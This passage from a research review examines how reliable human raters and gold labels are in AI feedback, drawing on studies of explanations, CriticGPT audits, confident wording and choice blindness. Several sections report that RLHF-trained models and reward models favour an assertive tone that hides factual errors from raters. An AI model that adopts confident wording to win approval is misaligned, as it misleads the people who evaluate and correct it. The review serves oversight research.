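But explanations don't always mislead people. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues showed people a claim, an AI's verdict and its certainty, and asked whether they could rely on the verdict. People could also click to see two pieces of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and that people often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive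 but misleading. People who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied less used the evidence more.

The two studies have different baselines. Warren and colleagues asked everyone to judge a verdict, so people without an explanation presumably still had something to defer to. Jain and colleagues compared their assisted raters with people who saw nothing from the AI. Most of the harm may come from showing a verdict with a confidence score, and an explanation may add little more.

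### The benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again after many of them had gained experience. Unaided individuals got 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they got 74.1% right, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the ten experiments.

Search results and quotes no longer made a clear difference to accuracy. The AI's full output, which included a verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%. When the researchers again combined the raters' majority verdicts with the AI's, accuracy was 90.3% when practised raters had no help, 90.5% when they saw search results and quotes, and 88.9% when they saw the full output.

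These results cast some doubt on the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The raters who produced the higher figure had seen quotes, but the researchers had opened that experiment to all previous participants. Individually, those raters got 75.1% of the 280 sentences right, only a point more than practised raters later managed without help. Jain and colleagues name practice as a possible reason for the high score. A company choosing between a better assistant and more experienced raters would have some reason to start with the raters.

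Paying raters for accuracy helped less. The researchers offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, which were also harder for people, unaided accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was just statistically significant. The bonus did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict from following its mistakes. A bonus can make raters try harder, but these raters may not have known where to direct the extra effort.

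### An earlier contest between a crowd and a checker

In 2024 Wei and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They had built SAFE, an automated checker that splits a long answer into individual facts and looks each one up with Google Search. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's ratings matched those of crowd raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, a re-check found SAFE right in 76.

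If the sample is typical, the crowd was wrong on at least 21% of all facts (76% of the 28% in dispute), and SAFE on at least 7%. Both figures are minimums because the re-check covered only disagreements, so it missed any mistakes the crowd and SAFE shared. If one in ten of the agreed verdicts were also wrong, both error rates would rise by about 7 points.

Wei and colleagues called the checker's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, told his followers that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". His objection to the word is fair, because beating crowd workers is little evidence that the checker would beat a professional fact-checker. The objection matters less for AI training, because much of the feedback there comes from crowd workers and contractors. That makes crowd workers a reasonable comparison, provided they had a fair chance.

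The crowd labels came from FActScore, an earlier project on AI-written biographies, and some of their apparent errors may result from limits on the sources annotators could use. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, point out that FActScore restricted its annotators to preset Wikipedia pages. They give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that credits Taylor Hackford with directing *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page supports this, but Flaherty's does not. An annotator who looked only at Flaherty's page and marked the fact unsupported would have correctly judged what that page supports, yet a checker with access to the whole web would seem to have caught an error.

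Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with three annotators who could use the whole internet to check 786 biographical facts. SAFE agreed with the majority of annotators 84.5% of the time. Unequal access to sources likely explains part of the rise from 72%, though the facts and annotators also changed. *Verify with Caution* (2025) also cites earlier work that identifies such differences in information as a major source of apparent error in automated checkers.

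### The people behind the gold labels

Both DeepMind studies score people against verdicts that ultimately rest on human judgment. Jain and colleagues used trained raters, reviewed some of the labels themselves, and found them "very accurate". That is better than using an untrained crowd, but small errors could still change a conclusion if they affected the labels it depends on.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the human majority beat the AI by 10.8 points, or about 30 sentences. If the trained raters and the Prolific majority had both accepted a plausible falsehood that only the AI flagged, correcting the gold label would take one correct answer from the human majority and give one to the AI. Fifteen such corrections, about 5% of the 280, would erase the difference. Errors in the opposite direction would widen it, and nothing in the paper shows that the labels lean either way. But people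 probably share more blind spots with other people than with a search-based AI, and gold labels are most likely to be wrong on hard sentences.

An error rate of 5% would not be unusual. *FEVER* (2018), a large collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, reviewed 227 of its own examples and found 91.2% correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, most of them concerned with whether a document supports a statement. It found 117 wrong labels and 159 items too ambiguous to have a clear answer. Fixing or removing these changed the ranking of the AI checkers tested, and MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth.

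The dataset totals before and after the clean-up imply that at least 70 of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". The original labellers had therefore rejected supported statements more often than they had accepted unsupported ones. People who check a statement against a long document can miss the passage that supports it, which is a different failure from being persuaded by good prose. This count may be biased, however, because AI models selected which labels were rechecked.

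Seo and colleagues sent only 344 items to human reviewers, all of them cases in which an AI checker disputed the label and other models approved its reasoning. This saves a great deal of work but, like the SAFE re-check, misses mistakes that the checker and the label share. Reviewing only the disagreements also favours the checker, because its score can rise but never fall when nobody revisits the wrong labels it agreed with.

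A disputed label can still be correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited multiple-choice tests on cybersecurity, using an automated verifier to check questions on which at least half the models had chosen the same answer and the answer key had marked it wrong. The verifier upheld the original label in 653 cases and found it mistaken in 238.

Hiring experts doesn't remove the problem. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 (60.8%) correctly. Only 23 of these claims were sound, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were planted errors they had accepted. They therefore accepted between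 28% and 47% of the false claims, even though they knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests.

The specialists did much better when they reviewed AI verdicts that disagreed with the current label and came with evidence. After three rounds with successively stronger AI checkers, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. They showed little over-reliance on the AI. In 16.1% of cases the specialist was initially right and the AI was wrong, and specialists switched to the AI's verdict in about one in six of these. They knew the subject and had given their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

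In another 11.2% of cases the specialist and the AI were both wrong, and no specialist corrected a mistake they shared with the AI. Huang and colleagues know about these cases only because they had planted the errors themselves. They warn that repeated revisions can fit the gold labels to the AI checkers' tendencies. They plan a new expert review whenever updates change more than 5% of the verdicts.

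Researchers can look for shared mistakes among ordinary claims by having reviewers check both agreements and disputes without seeing the existing verdict. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the authors independently labelled 300 claims this way, half accepted by an automated checker and half rejected. They worked from up to ten search results per claim, plus Wikipedia passages for biographies, and could answer "cannot tell from evidence".

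## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Jain and colleagues asked raters about one sentence at a time, but most raters judge whole answers. An answer's tone, length and layout can influence them as well as its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a factual error lowers an answer's score and whether a confident tone makes people miss the error.

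### What a factual error costs an answer

The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of Prolific raters scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusing a reasonable request, stating something false, or misrepresenting information in the prompt (a failure of groundedness).

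The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error cost:

$$\text{score}_i \approx b - \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\, e_{ij}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is 1 if raters marked error j in text i and 0 if they didn't, b is the expected score of a text with no marked errors, and $w_j$ is the number of points error j takes off. The weights come from Lasso, a method that penalises large weights and sets a weight to zero if the error does little to explain the scores.

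Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The four with no weight were the rarest, so the data provide little evidence about their effect. Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more, but this doesn't explain the low weight for factual errors, because raters marked them in about 6% of texts and refusals in only about 2%.

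The low weight could mean that the people giving scores noticed false statements and forgave them, or that they never noticed them. Noise may also have lowered the weight, because unreliable marks pull it towards zero and raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, against 0.94 for refusals).

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the text next to it more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked these texts as factually wrong more often, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

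Raters who marked errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely than did raters who only gave a score. Asking about errors first is an easy way to make overall scores depend more on them, but it only helps with errors that raters can find.

### Changing the tone

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five models answer the same kinds of prompts under hidden instructions. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", another for an authoritative and persuasive one, and two more for simple or complex language. The models also answered without any such instruction, for a total of 1,500 answers. Crowd raters marked the errors in all of them, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves.

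The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

| Instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresented prompt, crowd | Misrepresented prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
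| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, but the crowd reported them in only a third as many. Even if every error the crowd reported was real, it would have wrongly accepted at least about 43% of the faulty cautious answers and 91% of the faulty assertive ones. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowd reported.

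These rates are rough because the researchers' percentages come from small groups of answers. The researchers marked 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones as faulty, a difference that could be chance. They also knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each answer, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The crowd's figures are harder to dismiss because they come from several hundred answers. Even if the assertive answers were no worse than the cautious ones, the crowd still reported errors in them only a third as often.

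Hosking and colleagues also give some evidence, which they call preliminary, that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, although good answers may simply sound more assured. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. But Cohere had also tuned Command on people's preference scores, and the two models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

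All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so a 20% error rate on such simple tasks is weak evidence about current models. The finding about raters should hold for longer, because people still have to decide whether to look up a confident claim.

### A penalty for doubt

Later work suggests that raters penalize expressions of doubt more than they reward expressions of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people hard questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether it began with an expression of certainty or a plain "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The researchers also found that raters in preference-pair datasets were biased against answers that expressed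 uncertainty.

Reward models learn a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they gave higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence, whether or not people had preferred those answers. The reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) also scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

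### Length, references and completeness

Raters also treat length as a sign of quality. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, overall scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. Two analysts then studied the evaluators' scores and comments. The evaluators tended to treat length, the number of references and apparent completeness as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist. One complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief". The evaluators also confused the criteria on the form, for example by lowering an answer's correctness score because it lacked depth.

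In the last round, the researchers asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts considered this list speculation, but none of the evaluators reported a problem.

The study describes habits but doesn't measure how common they are. All five judges came from the six-person research team of doctoral candidates and professors at one Portuguese university. The researchers don't report what share of errors the evaluators missed, and the evaluators couldn't assess references in the first round because of a mistake in pasting the citations. Both evaluators and analysts said the work overloaded them, which may have made them rely on surface cues more than usual. But they were experienced academics who knew that the study was about chatbot errors,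 and they still missed some.

Raters can also miss a bad sentence in a mostly sound answer. A summary is usually defined as faithful to its source only if every sentence is, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this rule. They had five AI judges rate each sentence in four collections of summaries that people had labelled as a whole. In two collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence ratings more closely than they matched the strict rule, whichever judge's ratings were used. In the other two, this held for three of the five judges.

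Between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the collection, contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged. A human reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The original raters could have caught these because they had the source document.

### Falsehoods planted in good answers

Researchers can test raters more directly by adding errors themselves. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) did so in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* while preparing a test for AI judges. They took 106 answers, mostly on Korean culture, that people had scored above four out of five. They removed 18 unsuitable ones, such as invented stories, and had someone insert false information into the other 88. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. The researchers kept 54 cases and dropped 34 in which, they report, the reviewers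 could not identify the errors.

Son and colleagues kept a planted falsehood only if all three reviewers called the passage false, and 34 of 88 (39%) failed that test. The share of wrong verdicts could be anywhere from 13% (34 of 264), if one reviewer missed each of the 34, to 39%, if all three did. Some of the edits may also have failed to make the passage false.

Even 13% would be a notable rate, because the reviewers knew exactly where to look, while an ordinary rater has to find the suspicious passage first. The review also removed the most convincing falsehoods from the test, leaving only those that all three reviewers had recognised. A company that made gold questions this way would end up with too few plausible errors.

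### Raters who don't look and raters who are persuaded

More time and better pay should help raters who miss errors because they don't check for them, but raters who do check and take fluent prose as a sign of truth need evidence or knowledge that they don't have.

Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay suggests that the raters did little checking. Raters earned 60 pence for marking the errors in a pair of answers, and median pay across the study was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate they spent less than three minutes on each pair, about as long as Jain and colleagues' raters took to check one sentence. The tone of the answers made a difference, so the raters must have read enough to notice it, but the experiment can't show whether they used it instead of checking or were reassured by it after trying to check.

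The averaging that Zhang and colleagues found is also compatible with both explanations. Raters may read every sentence and let the good ones outweigh the bad. But a rater who checks just one sentence, picked at random, would produce the same average, because the probability of accepting a summary would equal its share of supported sentences.

Researchers who want to isolate the effect of persuasion need participants who have a reason to try but cannot check the answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave groups of 25 high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid 25 cents for each correct verdict. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones, the latter figure calculated from the reported accuracy.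 Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68% of the right ones and about 47% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly, since acceptance rose much more for right answers, and the five-point rise for wrong ones could be chance in groups this small. The study shows more clearly that people with money at stake still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so effort alone wasn't enough to catch most errors.

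In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, a task that required no outside facts. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. People who were told that a human had written the comments gave the fallacious ones an average of 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.40 from people who were told nothing about the author. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. The comments were identical, so the label must have made the fallacies more acceptable.

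People who saw the label "written by human", with or without a mention of AI assistance, also spent less time on the comments, about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the rest. This suggests that the two explanations work together, with a reassuring cue giving people a reason to stop checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly suggests that raters who find an answer hard to evaluate, or are too tired to try, may assume that longer answers are better.

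People can also accept a wrong answer because it matches a common misconception, even without persuasive wording. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% of the time when it was right, and they decided faster when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this result to their deliberate choice of questions that most people had answered incorrectly in a pilot, so it may not hold for ordinary questions.

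### When confidence is a fair cue

Trusting a confident answer can be reasonable, because people who know a subject usually sound surer than people who are guessing, and a rater who can't check the facts has little else to judge by. Confidence was somewhat informative in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023. On four-option multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt.

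Suppose a rater has to choose between one answer of each kind, and their chances of being right are independent. When only one is right, it will be the confident one in

$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.68}{0.53 \times 0.68 + 0.47 \times 0.32} \approx 71\%$$

of cases. That is much better than guessing, but it probably flatters the cue. Models may hedge more on hard questions, which would produce a gap between 53% and 32% even if confidence revealed nothing about which of two answers to the same question was right.

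Confidence is a much poorer guide when the rater is judging whether a single answer is correct. Someone who accepted every confident answer from these models would be wrong 47% of the time. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an instruction set the tone, regardless of the model's knowledge. If training rewards a confident tone, a model can also adopt it for every answer, and tone will then no longer help raters tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

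A few confidently worded wrong answers can make people worse at judging when to rely on an AI, even after its wording becomes reliable again. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a quiz in which they gained a point for relying on an AI's answer when it was right and lost one when it was wrong. For one group, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. This group scored lower than people whose AI had always matched its wording to its accuracy, and still did in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again.

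## Errors in ChatGPT training answers that people had rated flawless

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) reported hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had marked "flawless". They found the errors with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they had trained to find faults in other models' answers. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. They built it to help raters review computer code, then tried it on ChatGPT's general training data.

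### An earlier critic for summaries

OpenAI had tested a similar idea two years before. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. They then asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either without help or with up to eight of the model's critiques. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

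Raters with help listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave an average score of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They also found the deliberate flaws more often, in 45% of cases compared with 27%, which suggests that the extra criticism wasn't just fussiness.

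The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws that raters listed with help to be valid, and 73% of those listed without it. The share barely changed, but raters listed more flaws with help, so they also listed more invalid ones. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

### Planting bugs in ChatGPT's code

A critic model learns to find errors from examples, and raters can't supply examples of errors they miss. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could consult a critic model while they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

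Each contractor then ranked three AI critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, much as they would train ChatGPT. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

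Contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers also reviewed code, so that their critiques could be compared with CriticGPT's. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

### How people and critics did

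On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than people did, though McAleese and colleagues plot these detection rates without giving the figures. They also trained separate models to tell whether code contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs.

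The researchers attribute the human result mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Haste is unlikely to explain a bug missed in a 50-minute review, but unfamiliarity with a library can, even when the reviewer is experienced.

To study naturally occurring errors, the researchers used code that a rater had already given a low score, with a clear description of the fault. CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller on these errors.

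| Critiques compared on natural bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person | 62.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |

These are preferences between critiques, so 50% would mean no difference. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the second result as people with help outperforming those without it "60% of the time". That doesn't mean they caught 60% of the bugs, or 60% more bugs.

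Like gold questions, planted bugs let researchers count what reviewers miss. They also allow a rough estimate of the total number of natural bugs. If reviewers catch a quarter of the planted bugs and find ten natural ones, there may be about 40 natural bugs in all, assuming both kinds are equally hard to find. In OpenAI's data the planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the natural ones, so the estimate would probably be too high. But raters had already caught the natural bugs in this data, so those bugs were probably easier to find than the ones raters miss. To find natural errors that nobody had noticed, the researchers had to search the answers that raters had approved.

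### Rechecking the approved answers

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to critique a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". If the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

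The researchers don't say how many answers CriticGPT read or flagged. If "hundreds of errors" means at least 200, contractors must have reviewed at least about 830 flagged answers. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although the researchers don't give an exact share. CriticGPT had trained on critiques of code, so its ability to find faults seems to carry over to other subjects.

A confirmed flag is good evidence that the first rater missed an error, because a second person who was shown a specific alleged fault agreed that it was serious. But the second person may have deferred to a persuasive critique, as raters deferred to the AI's verdicts in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. Some of the problems may also have been something other than false statements, such as an ignored instruction.

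The confirmation rate was four times the rate in the exercise without critiques, perhaps because CriticGPT picked out worse answers or because its critiques made the second rater stricter. The critiques could have done so by revealing real faults or by suggesting false ones. To separate these effects, OpenAI could have asked contractors to review flagged answers without the critiques. It could also have attached false critiques to sound answers and measured how often contractors confirmed the critiques.

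The other 76% of flags weren't necessarily false alarms. Some may have identified minor faults, and others serious ones that the second contractor didn't recognise.

### Why 24% is not the error rate

The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT flagged. Suppose that it flags a share f of the "flawless" answers, that contractors judge every flag correctly, and that a share m of the unflagged answers also contain serious errors. The share of all "flawless" answers with serious errors is then

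$$e = 0.24f + m(1-f)$$

If CriticGPT flags 10% of the answers and the rest are sound, 2.4% of all the answers contain errors. If it flags 10% and 5% of the rest contain errors, the total is 6.9%. If it flags half the answers and the rest are sound, the total is 12%. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of the answers CriticGPT flagged or what share of the unflagged answers contain errors. To estimate the second share, someone would have to check a random sample of unflagged answers.

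The 6% from the exercise without critiques looks more like a general error rate, but second raters can miss errors too. If they catch only half the errors, the true rate is 12%, or lower if they also mark down some sound answers.

The share of approved answers that are wrong differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers. They approve 900, of which 54 (6%) are wrong, and reject 100, all of them wrong. Their false acceptance rate is 35%, because they approved 54 of the 154 wrong answers. When a model is usually right, its approved answers will contain few errors even if raters are bad at spotting them.

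### Invented bugs and nitpicks

CriticGPT's critiques contained far more nitpicks (trivial complaints) and invented bugs than people's did, though fewer than ChatGPT's. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT wrote code that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's address began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly objected that files in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass. But it also complained that the code opened files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the other issues.

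A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. To control this, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which point out more real problems but also include more made-up ones. The researchers don't know which value is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of ratings for each value and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

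OpenAI also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. These teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but with more nitpicks and invented bugs. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they caught a similar number of bugs and reported fewer false ones. The contractors therefore mainly filtered CriticGPT's output, and some false alarms got through. OpenAI acknowledged that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

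People working without AI can also report errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 errors that people had marked in computer-generated texts and judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct, about the same as for language models. The incorrect annotations include real errors put in the wrong category, so the result doesn't mean that people invented more than half of the errors.

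### Bug reports and preference labels

A better list of bugs improves a preference label only if it helps the rater choose the better answer. McAleese and colleagues tested whether AI critiques help raters do this on competition programming problems, where automatic tests show which solution works. Contractors saw one working solution and one faulty one, with AI critiques of both. They had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

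This was a hard test for the critic. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem to find faulty ones that people would struggle to identify, but used only one critique of each, from an early version of the critic. They suspect this imbalance explains the result. Saunders and colleagues had also tried a comparison task first and found it harder to work with than listing flaws. So the evidence that critics help people find faults is much stronger than the evidence that they improve preference labels.

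McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether training on ratings made with CriticGPT's help would produce a better model. They warn that critic models could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. For example, a critic that flagged the same harmless feature in every answer could bias many raters in the same direction.

### Later audits

In 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its rating process. The following year, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They had trained a newer code reviewer for OpenAI that can read a whole project and run its code. They accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a noisy tool. Their aim was to maximise the expected value of each reported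 bug:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

The same calculation can be applied to the "flawless" answers. If a flag has a 24% chance of being right and a false alarm wastes only the effort of the check, checking is worthwhile when finding an error is worth more than about 4.2 checks. False alarms that lead raters to mislabel sound answers would raise that threshold. Trębacz and colleagues say that over-sensitive checks are acceptable in training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. They also report that the new reviewer exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that OpenAI had trusted, but they don't say how many.

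Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit on a developer's approved training answers. McAleese and colleagues did not release their data, so outsiders can't rerun it. Researchers working with other kinds of data have also found that AI can find errors in labels people had accepted. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to check existing datasets and estimated that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. Where the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were human errors. That success rate is much higher than 24%, but it covers only the most confident flags.

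Datasets approved by experts can still contain many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced corrections to errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse used people and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI, and found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

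Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared how 114 models answered about 19,000 test questions, many of which asked for the best of two or more answers. Stronger models usually agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones do, so the researchers flagged 874 questions where the reverse was true. GPT-5.4, drawing on several other models' judgments, classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

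These figures imply about 710 doubtful labels among the flagged questions and 550 among the others. The method was very good at choosing which labels to check but missed roughly two fifths of the doubtful ones. CriticGPT may have missed a similar or much larger share. Land and Bikel's study differs from OpenAI's audit because many of the bad labels came from mechanical rules instead of raters, and AI models gave the final verdicts.

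Asking AI models to confirm errors that AI has flagged is a weak check because models can share a mistake. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes tests made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, where only one sentence in each pair should sound right to a native speaker. In two pairs from a Quebec French test, almost all native speakers chose the intended word, while the AI validators and most of the tested models preferred the other. Deleting such pairs would inflate the models' scores by removing questions they get wrong. The researchers recommend sending flagged pairs to several human judges instead.

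Some methods for cleaning training data skip that step. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes using a language model to score both answers in a preference pair, then deleting the pair or reversing its label if the rejected answer scores higher. If OpenAI had automatically marked down every "flawless" answer that CriticGPT flagged, about three quarters of those changes would have lacked its contractors' support. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) instead uses AI flags to decide which labels in two logic datasets people should recheck first. That approach works well only if the AI rarely flags correct labels, so the researchers advise checking how often it does so on a small sample before using it on new data.

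## Swapped choices and inconsistent answers

A preference label is useful only if the rater weighed the two answers before choosing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters know their own choices by secretly switching them. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

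### Fifty raters and a switched page

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each read 20 prompts, each with two AI answers, and clicked on the one they thought was better. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw one answer on a new page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to give a written reason. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other answer, so participants had to rely on memory.

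The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them never objected. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine of those 39 described the swaps, so 20 people in all showed some awareness of them.

Wu used language models, with a manual check, to sort the written reasons by the answer they drew on.

| What the written reason did | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
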